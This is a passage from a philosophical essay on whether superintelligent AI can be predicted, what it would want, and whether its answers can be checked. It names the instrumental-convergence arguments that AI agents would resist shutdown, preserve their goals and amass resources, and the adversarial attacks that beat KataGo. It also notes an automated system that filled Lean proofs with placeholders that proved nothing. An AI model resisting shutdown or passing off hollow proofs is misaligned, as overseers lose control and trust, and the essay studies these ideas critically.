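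Knowing that an agent will succeed may also leave out what we care about most, such as whether it will harm anyone along the way. You could correctly predict that a friend will get you to the airport without predicting that they will drive at 120 miles an hour on the pavement, endangering pedestrians.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable, meaning that we cannot "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions it will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

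Being able to predict an agent's decisions does not by itself make someone as smart as the agent. If a superintelligence told its secretary every morning what it would do that day, and always kept to the plan, the secretary could predict and copy its decisions perfectly without being as smart as it is. Similarly, a chess novice can play two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and make grandmaster moves all evening by passing each grandmaster's moves on to the other. The proof therefore needs to exclude help from the agent or from a copy of it, as Arbital's version of the principle does.

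The number of decisions a person can predict also matters. A superintelligence driving in London would presumably keep left and stop at red lights, and any competent driver can predict this without being as smart as a superintelligence. To contradict the definition, a person would have to match the superintelligence in nearly all domains. Even within one domain, you might predict 95% of a chess program's moves and still lose because the other 5% decided the game.

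With these repairs, the proof shows that no unaided person could correctly predict all of a superintelligence's decisions in the domains where it exceeds us. This is roughly Vinge's Principle. The proof doesn't rule out predicting a particular decision, or making other forecasts about the agent. We can use Elo's formula to forecast results for players whose moves we can't predict, and many of those forecasts are accurate.

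Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions could do better than chance, and he quotes people who are more optimistic, including Michael Nielsen and Bostrom. Nielsen, a physicist, suggests working out what the laws of physics exclude. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Nielsen's approach is safer, because Bostrom's forecast also depends on what the superintelligence would want.

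Yampolskiy also cites a result by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld about cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some of these grids, there seems to be no quicker way to find out what every cell will do than to run all the steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of them by ignoring small details. This is similar to predicting who will win a game without predicting the moves, although a cellular automaton has no goal.

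He is less convincing when he suggests estimating how much an agent will surprise us from how far its intelligence exceeds ours. RandomBlue would surprise us at least as often as Deep Blue, even though it is a worse player. A very strong program might even surprise a good player less than a mediocre program would, because the strong program always plays the best move, which a good player can sometimes find.

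The paper's conclusion that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever doesn't follow either. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could stop it from playing illegal ones by having it choose only from a list of legal moves. We can sometimes guarantee something about every action an agent might take without predicting which it will take. But nobody has a list of the harmless actions available to an agent in the outside world. Yampolskiy argues that there are endless routes to any goal and that most of them are unsafe, which is a better reason for worry than his proof.

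### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Forecasts of success can also fail, even when the agent is very strong and everybody knows its goal. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. They can also capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself.

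The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but KataGo learned nothing from the games. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary.

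The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when using 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best human players. With ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

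The adversary is a terrible Go player. Human amateurs beat it easily because they notice what it is doing to the ring. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and ordinary humans beat the adversary. No set of ratings can describe this cycle. Under Elo's formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo, and therefore far stronger than any human.

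One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

In these games, KataGo left its ring to be captured because it evaluated the position incorrectly. A viewer who applied the advice about Deep Blue's surprising moves would have assumed that it had a deep plan.

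KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions taken from the attack. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version of KataGo. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence:

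- KataGo's developers kept adding attack positions to its practice games. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when that version used 65,536 steps of search per move. Another adversary found a different weakness, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games at 512 steps, but did less well when KataGo searched further.
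- The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had met, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A newly trained adversary won 81% at 512 steps, though only 4% at 4,096.
- They built a Go program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame. It lost 78% of games to another ring attack.

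The defences helped somewhat, since the attacks now took more computing to find. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computing. But the next adversary always found another attack, usually with a ring of a different shape, although a human who had learned to stop one kind of ring could easily stop the others. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the program's opponents share its blind spots and so never expose them. Versions of KataGo since May 2024 may have done better.

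These results show that how well an agent's record predicts its success depends heavily on the opponents it has faced. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Its years of excellent results were good evidence of how it would do against people trying to play good Go, but very poor evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

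KataGo's defeats offer less comfort to anyone hoping to outwit a superintelligence. The adversary needed a huge number of games against an opponent that never changed, and a superintelligence might not let us play that many. It might also learn from its defeats, as a human would after losing two ring-shaped groups of stones. The expert beat a bot whose network he couldn't inspect, but only because a computer had already found the weakness. Without such help, a person playing KataGo should still expect to lose.

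### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that agents can't all be ranked on one scale of intelligence, though phrases like "smarter than us" suggest a scale on which any agent above us would beat us at everything. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and there is no correct way to weight them. Humans seem generally intelligent partly because we think about the goals and environments that suit us, rather than, say, the bottom of the sea, where almost any human plan would fail.

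Two choices of weights can produce different rankings without either ranking being wrong. Suppose system A scores 9 at mathematics and 3 at negotiation, while system B scores 5 and 6. If both skills count equally, A leads by 12 to 11. If negotiation counts double, B leads by 17 to 15.

But a system that scored 10 and 7 would beat both A and B however the scores were weighted. A superintelligence would have almost the same advantage over us, since it would exceed us in nearly all domains. The idea of superintelligence therefore doesn't depend on a single scale, but the expectation that a machine will pass through a human-like stage on its way there does depend on one. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it much more likely that AI systems will far exceed us at some things while remaining worse than us at others. They may be right, but this is a prediction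 about how engineers will build AI systems, and the absence of a single scale doesn't establish it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works like ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. Strange intelligences can combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, even within one domain. KataGo fits this description well, although their own example is image recognition. Researchers can make changes to a picture that people don't notice but that cause a program to mislabel it completely. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

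Recent AI models are similarly uneven. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while leading models still misread most analogue clocks in a test that people found easy. Such examples soon go out of date, because developers can train a model to overcome a weakness once someone points it out. As with KataGo, fixing one weakness doesn't show that there are no others.

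Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure is not evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one excellent score, such as on an IQ test, is not evidence that it has broad abilities. The conclusion about failures is sound for judging how capable a system is, but less helpful for deciding whether to rely on it. Losing the ring was compatible with outstanding intelligence, but it would still matter to someone who was relying on KataGo to win.

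The advice about high scores also applies to forecasts of success. If a system beats us at chess, programming and mathematics, we can't assume that it would also beat us at negotiation or war. We would need evidence about those domains, or evidence that these abilities go together in systems of its kind. They may go together to some extent in humans, which is why we expect a brilliant mathematician to be able to read a clock. We would have to check whether the same is true of a machine that learned in a different way.

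## Does greater understanding settle what it would want?

We can often predict that an agent will reach its goal without predicting its moves, but only if we know the goal. We knew Deep Blue's goal because its programmers had given it one. If we did not design an agent, or designed it badly, we would have to learn its goal some other way. It would be convenient if we could infer the goal from the agent's understanding alone.

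Some people expect an agent that understands far more than we do to be good. Others expect it to want resources and its own survival, whatever else it wants. The most cautious expect only that its preferences will be consistent.

### Would it be good?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. If he is right, an agent with no ignorance would have to be good. The philosopher Richard Swinburne gave a more careful argument in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977). As *The Perfect Goodness of God* (2013) explains, he wanted to show that a perfectly free and omniscient person must also be perfectly good. His reasoning is roughly this:

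- An omniscient person knows every moral truth, and so knows which action is best.
- Anyone who recognises that an action is best recognises an overriding reason to do it.
- Nothing except reasons influences a perfectly free person.
- So a perfectly free and omniscient person always does what is best.

Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, reports asking Swinburne by email how he got from God doing morally good actions to God doing the best one. Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”*, holds that God does the best action if there is one, one of the equal best if several tie, and otherwise a good one. He needs the last case because, for every world God could create, there might be a better one.

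This argument depends on perfect freedom as well as knowledge. A smoker may know that she ought to stop and still light another cigarette. God has no such cravings because God is perfectly free, not because God is omniscient. Anyone who applies the argument to a machine has to explain why the machine would have nothing like a craving.

The argument also relies on two premises that many philosophers reject. The first is that there are moral truths for an agent with greater understanding to discover. Swinburne thinks we can settle many moral disagreements by reflective equilibrium, adjusting our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But two people who start from different judgements might each reach a consistent position and still disagree. Lambert's *The Metaethics of Theism* (2021) argues that even believers in God should give up the idea of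 moral truths and treat moral judgements as more like desires than beliefs. If that is right, a being could know everything without learning what to do.

The other premise is that knowing a moral truth motivates the knower. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If moral judgements are like desires, as Lambert holds, it is easy to see why they motivate us, but greater knowledge need not produce them. If they are beliefs about facts, an agent that knows more should get more of them right, but it is less clear why they would motivate it. Michael Smith called this tension "the moral problem" in his 1994 book of that name. He thought he could resolve it, but philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

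Evidence from humans gives little support to the premise that knowing what is right makes an agent want to do it. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors of ethics were much more likely than professors in other fields to say that regularly eating mammals is wrong, but about as likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. Perhaps the ethicists didn't know that eating meat was wrong, but that reply makes the premise hard to test, because we could say the same of anyone who failed to act.

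Even a good agent might not be good to us. Swinburne (2022) argues in *God's Moral Goodness* that God's obligations have much in common with ours. Murphy replies in *God is Not Best-Acting* that this argument has a gap that nobody can fill. He denies that God has "requiring" reasons, which God could not rationally decline to act on, to promote the welfare of creatures. Swinburne answers that the same general principles apply to God and to humans, but that their application varies with an agent's power, knowledge and freedom. This answer keeps God's goodness recognisable but makes God's actions harder to predict, since the same principles can allow different agents to do different things, as when a surgeon may cut a stranger open but a passer-by may not.

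### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence therefore need not have good motives. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi.

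The thesis is easiest to believe about a program that searches for plans. A chess program gives each position a score and looks for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program looks for ways to lose, and it calculates as well as before. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis along these lines. It begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and argues that agents like it could have essentially any goal. It then argues that humans could build human-level AI systems with a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence we could build.

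Bostrom has several replies to the view that moral knowledge motivates. Hume may be right that it doesn't. If Hume is wrong, the agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that Bostrom relies on the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. Such goals seem possible for a program whose goal sits in a line of code that nothing else can alter, but less obviously so for a mind that reconsiders its goals as it learns.

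Bostrom's last reply is that by "intelligence" he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man will accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, an agent could be brilliant at getting what it wants but lack whatever faculty we need to grasp moral truths fully.

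The strongest published criticism of the thesis targets this definition. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that warnings about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could surpass us and escape our control depends on general intelligence, while the claim that such machines could have any goal assumes only skill at choosing means. But an agent with general intelligence could presumably think about its goals too, as people do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, which would seem to involve asking whether a goal such as counting sand is worth pursuing.

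The criticism shows that Bostrom has not established his thesis for agents that are wise as well as skilful. It doesn't show that such agents would be good, because an agent that reconsiders its goals may have only its existing goals to judge them by. Müller and Cannon accept that machines with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage. An omniscient agent is a different case because it would hold any moral beliefs that are true. To defend the thesis for that agent, Bostrom would have to rely on Hume or on an overriding desire.

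The thesis is only about what is possible. It contradicts the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it doesn't establish how likely one is to be bad. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, though he suspects that a simple goal like calculating pi would be easier to give it than human values.

### Would it want certain means?

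An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and an agent that wants to make paperclips could both use more electricity. Bostrom argues more generally that some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples of such means are survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

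Each example depends on assumptions about the goal and the situation. Survival helps only if the goal extends into the future and the agent can do more for it by continuing to exist. An agent whose final goal is to switch itself off has no such reason to survive. Intelligence uses time and energy, so an agent with reliable expert advisers may not want more of it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

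An agent with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to count again. Each check is worth less than the last, but Bostrom points out that the agent will keep checking as long as doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do. This argument applies only to an agent that tries to make its chance of success as high as possible. An agent that only needed to be 99.9% sure would stop checking once it was.

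He expects the pressure to acquire resources to be greatest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could send out self-copying spacecraft and collect resources from other stars with little effort. He admits that we don't fully understand how rivals would change this. He warns that even if we know an agent will pursue these means, we can't easily predict how it will do so.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis by using decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were selected at random. He found some biases, including one towards keeping their desires and one towards choices that leave more options open later. The second can arise in a simple case with four possible outcomes, where an agent is equally likely to prefer any of them to the rest. If someone switches the agent off, it gets the first outcome,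 and if it stays on, it can choose among the other three. Three in four such agents would want to stay on, because their favourite outcome is among those three. If staying on let them choose among 99 outcomes, 99 in 100 would want to.

Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. The calculation also assumes that desires are random, but a company that trains an assistant to stop when told to is trying to give it a particular desire. The company may fail, but to estimate how likely that is, we need evidence about training rather than a count of possible goals.

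Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to one item on the list in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the one it dropped. A climber who loses interest in Everest isn't irrational for not buying a tent. The objection is convincing when a goal simply fades, but less so if the climber still longs to reach the summit and knowingly takes a pill that will end the longing, because at that moment she is ruining her chances of getting what she wants.

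### Would it at least be consistent?

Inconsistent preferences can cost money, in what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a traveller prefers Lisbon to Oslo, Oslo to Rome and Rome to Lisbon, and would pay more than $1 to swap either city in each pair for the one she prefers. She has a ticket to Lisbon, and the airline charges $1 for each change. She pays $1 to change to Rome, another to change to Oslo, and a third to change back to Lisbon. She now has the ticket she started with and $3 less, and her preferences would lead her to make the same changes again.

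She can escape this particular pump by looking ahead. Suppose the airline makes the three offers in that order and stops if she refuses one. She knows she would accept the last, so accepting the second would take her to Lisbon at a total cost of $3. She would rather go to Rome for $1, so she accepts only the first offer. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps collects several that are more elaborate and are meant to catch even agents who know every offer in advance.

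Many writers on AI safety have used such cases to argue that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility. That is, it would act as if it scored every outcome, multiplied each score by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. Otherwise, they say, it would sometimes follow a "dominated" strategy, one that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none. They assume that a superintelligence would avoid such strategies.

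In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem proves this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did prove that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, but dominated strategies don't appear in their theorem. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but that theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

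People often neither prefer one option to another nor feel indifferent between them. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album who doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. He calls this a preferential gap.

Gaps in her preferences seem to expose her to another money pump. Suppose she has the egg and someone offers her the album for it. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg for the album and $1. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may accept again, which leaves her with the egg she started with and a dollar less. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down keeping the egg for free, so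 she will not now pay a dollar to get it back. She keeps the album, which she likes no less than the egg minus a dollar.

The rule would be poor if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. That could happen only if each of the remaining options she liked best was worse than something she had already given up. But if she knew all the offers in advance, had no circular preferences and could predict her own later choices, she would have foreseen this and kept the better option.

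Eliezer Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and asked Thornley to describe what such an agent would do in a few situations and show that it was "incoherent yet not dominated". *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, which quotes the exchange, tries to provide an example with a scientist who searches for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion or to a Nobel prize, and she has no idea which is more likely. But a perfectly coherent scientist might make the same choice because she values the search itself. The post addresses this objection, but its answer depends on how finely we divide up her choices, and is hard to follow.

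A program looks for flats for a client and finds one by the park and one by the station, each for £1,000 a month. It sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, and it still does so if the rent on either drops by £10. But it always prefers to pay less for the same flat. No fixed scores fit these choices. The two flats would need equal scores at £1,000, since the program sometimes picks each, and then a £10 cut would make the cheaper one win every time. Yet the program never pays more for a flat than it could have paid, because if it has turned down the park flat at £990, it won't later take it at £1,000.

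A program with one small gap is almost a maximiser, as Yudkowsky could reply, but an agent could have many gaps or large ones. Thornley has shown that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences, but not that advanced AI systems will have incomplete ones. That depends on how people build them.

In any case, we could infer little about an agent's aims from its coherence. A miser and a philanthropist can both have perfectly consistent preferences. If we allow preferences over entire histories of the world, we can even describe any behaviour as maximising a score, by assigning 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it did and 0 to every other. An argument that coherent agents are dangerous therefore needs a further premise about which outcomes those agents value.

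### Ants with human servants

If we can't infer a superintelligence's goals from its understanding, we might try to give it goals we choose. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks whether a much weaker mind could do this well. He imagines that ants have made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by the servants. He assumes that the humans really want what the ants specified, so anything that goes wrong comes from the specification.

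In the first memoir, the humans do tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so when an epidemic comes they can only keep building bridges. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near the nest, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ants to have more to kill. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

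Tighter rules cause different trouble:

- The humans may learn about the disease but still do only the familiar tasks. The colonies die.
- They may only give the ants information. The ants can understand where food is, but not what an infection is.
- They may act on their knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away, but they can't develop an antifungal treatment.

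In the sixth memoir, the ant hill is sacred, and the humans may do anything except alter it. They colonise the galaxy to protect the ants from meteorites, while the ants stay as they were. In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After some controversy, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that a few ants should travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would no longer be much like ants.

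The analogy with ants is unfair to us in one respect, because we can ask for "whatever will cure this disease" without knowing how the cure works, and ants can't. A patient who knows no medicine can tell a surgeon that she wants to walk without pain, and can judge afterwards whether she does. So a weaker mind can specify results that it would recognise. It can also ask the stronger one to stop and explain before doing anything drastic, although the explanation may not help.

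But we can specify only the results we think of. The humans who farmed anteaters did kill a great many of them, as the ants wanted. The patient doesn't tell the surgeon to leave her kidneys where they are, because the two share many assumptions about what patients want. We could not be sure which assumptions we shared with a superintelligence, and we might have no words to rule out some side effects. We could ask it to avoid anything we would object to if we understood it, but then we would be relying on the Council.

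Conitzer accepts that many alignment researchers may have a less extreme machine in mind, perhaps one far better than us at engineering but not as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Their methods may suit that machine. For the extreme case, he thinks much depends on whether moral truths exist. If they do, we might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to an agent that is more likely than we are to find them, provided it also acts on them. Even then, he adds, the right thing might be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

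### Where its goals would come from

If an agent understands more than we do, we can draw conclusions mostly about how well it would pursue a goal. It would be better than we are at seeing what would serve any given goal, including ours, and it would probably know what we wanted. If there are moral truths that a mind can discover, it would have a better chance of discovering them. But none of this makes it want anything. To conclude that it would be good, we also have to assume that moral knowledge motivates it and that no stronger motive overrides that knowledge. To conclude that it would gather resources, we have to assume that it has a goal that more resources would serve and that the benefits of gathering them outweigh the drawbacks in its situation. We can't even conclude that it would maximise expected utility without assuming that something has made its preferences complete.

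We can learn more about the agent's goals from how it was made. Bostrom suggests that if its designers know how to give it a lasting goal, we can expect it to pursue the one they chose. He also suggests that an agent made by copying a human brain might inherit the original person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. Today's language models fit neither description neatly, because developers train them on human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, without writing the resulting goals into the program.

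Rewarding an agent for one thing can make it value another. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* gives the example of evolution, which favoured animals that left more descendants. Friendship and play helped mammals do so, but mammals value them for their own sake. The post takes this as evidence against modelling agents as pursuing fixed final goals. The example shows at least that we can't infer an agent's goals just from what its training rewarded. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for descendants would be unlikely to predict that people would invent ways to have sex without conceiving.

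## Can we trust its answers if we cannot follow its reasoning?

We might not need to know a superintelligence's goals if we could check its answers. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose you ask a machine for the prime factors of a 600-digit number and it gives you two 300-digit numbers. A laptop can confirm in seconds that both are prime and that they multiply to the original number. If they pass, the answer is correct regardless of how the machine found it or what its goals were.

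Computer scientists call the strong party in such an exchange the prover and the weak party the verifier. The prover gives an answer with some support, which the verifier checks. A number's factors need no further support because the verifier can multiply them, but many true claims have no support short enough to read. The verifier can still check some of those claims by asking the prover questions.

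### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other only by relabelling its points. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, because the verifier then only has to compare the lines. Showing that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because with 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible relabellings, too many for the verifier to check.

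Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this in 1986. Each round has three steps:

- The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
- It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
- The prover says which graph the shuffled one came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so a cheating prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

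Suppose a friend says two colas taste different, but they taste the same to you. You could test her by pouring them where she can't see and asking her which is which. If she were right 20 times in a row, you would believe her, even if you still couldn't taste the difference.

The verifier doesn't have to assume anything about the prover's honesty, goals or methods, but it must keep the coin toss secret. A prover that could see the toss, for example by breaking into the verifier's computer, could cheat every time.

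### Checking a sum with 2¹⁰⁰ terms

A verifier can check a huge range of claims by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. The class IP contains the problems for which such a prover can convince the verifier of true answers, but almost never of false ones. The verifier may toss coins, but its running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that a prover could, for example, convince a verifier that White can force a win within n² moves on an n-by-n chessboard, without showing it every line of play.

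The main technique is to turn the claim into one about a polynomial. Suppose g is a polynomial in 100 variables, none of them raised to a power above three. The prover claims that K is the sum of g's values over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, too many for the verifier to add up. To keep the numbers small, both parties use only remainders after division by a prime p of about a trillion.

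The prover first leaves one variable, X, free and adds up over the other 99. This gives a short polynomial s(X), which it sends to the verifier. The verifier checks that

s(0) + s(1) = K

If K is wrong, the true s would fail this check, so the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass. The verifier then picks a random number r and asks the prover to show that s(r) is the correct total when X equals r. Two different polynomials of degree three can agree for at most three values of X, so the false polynomial has at most a three-in-a-trillion chance of giving the correct total at r. Otherwise, the prover has another false total to defend, with one variable fewer.

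After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier calculates g for the random numbers it has chosen. The chance that a false claim survives is at most 100 × 3/10¹², or about three in ten billion. The verifier ends up almost certain that the total is K without knowing why.

An interactive proof doesn't help if the prover can't find the answer, and a real superintelligence would not have unlimited computing power. The verifier also needs a precisely stated claim, and nobody knows how to turn the question of whether a new drug is worth its side effects into a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values.

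### What Lean certifies

Mathematical claims are precise enough for a simpler kind of check. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. At a billion steps per second, a computer would need less than two weeks to check the proof that would take a person 32 million years to read.

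If the kernel has no relevant bug, a proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the author has added. People still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended, and Lean's conventions can mislead them. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean sets 3 − 5 to 0. This makes "if a − b = 0, then a = b" false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true for the integers.

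A proof can also pass while leaving out the difficult part. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to put the disproof into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory needed, and one team's automated system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest results. This is honest if the theorem lists the assumptions, but someone has to read them to know what was left unproved.

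Another problem is that when an AI system writes a proof in English and then a Lean version, the English proof can be wrong even if Lean accepts the second version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the expression itself is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, Astra returned a correct proof that used the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

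Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. One estimate stated in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean code proves a weaker estimate that uses five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters a good deal to someone trying to learn from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

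Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities. But as with Turing's theorem, this general result doesn't rule out getting countless particular cases right.

In one recent case, experts accepted a result without fully understanding its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, stands on firm mathematical ground. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The committee had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said it did "not claim to fully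 understand" the 1,147-page written proof. This division of labour was sensible because Lean could check the steps, while the physicists could check whether the formal statement was about Yang–Mills theory, which Lean could not.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI had taken responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in an earlier set of ten results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This time it called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some unformalised results could have flaws.

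A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

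Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but we can't treat that as the error rate, because nobody has checked most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

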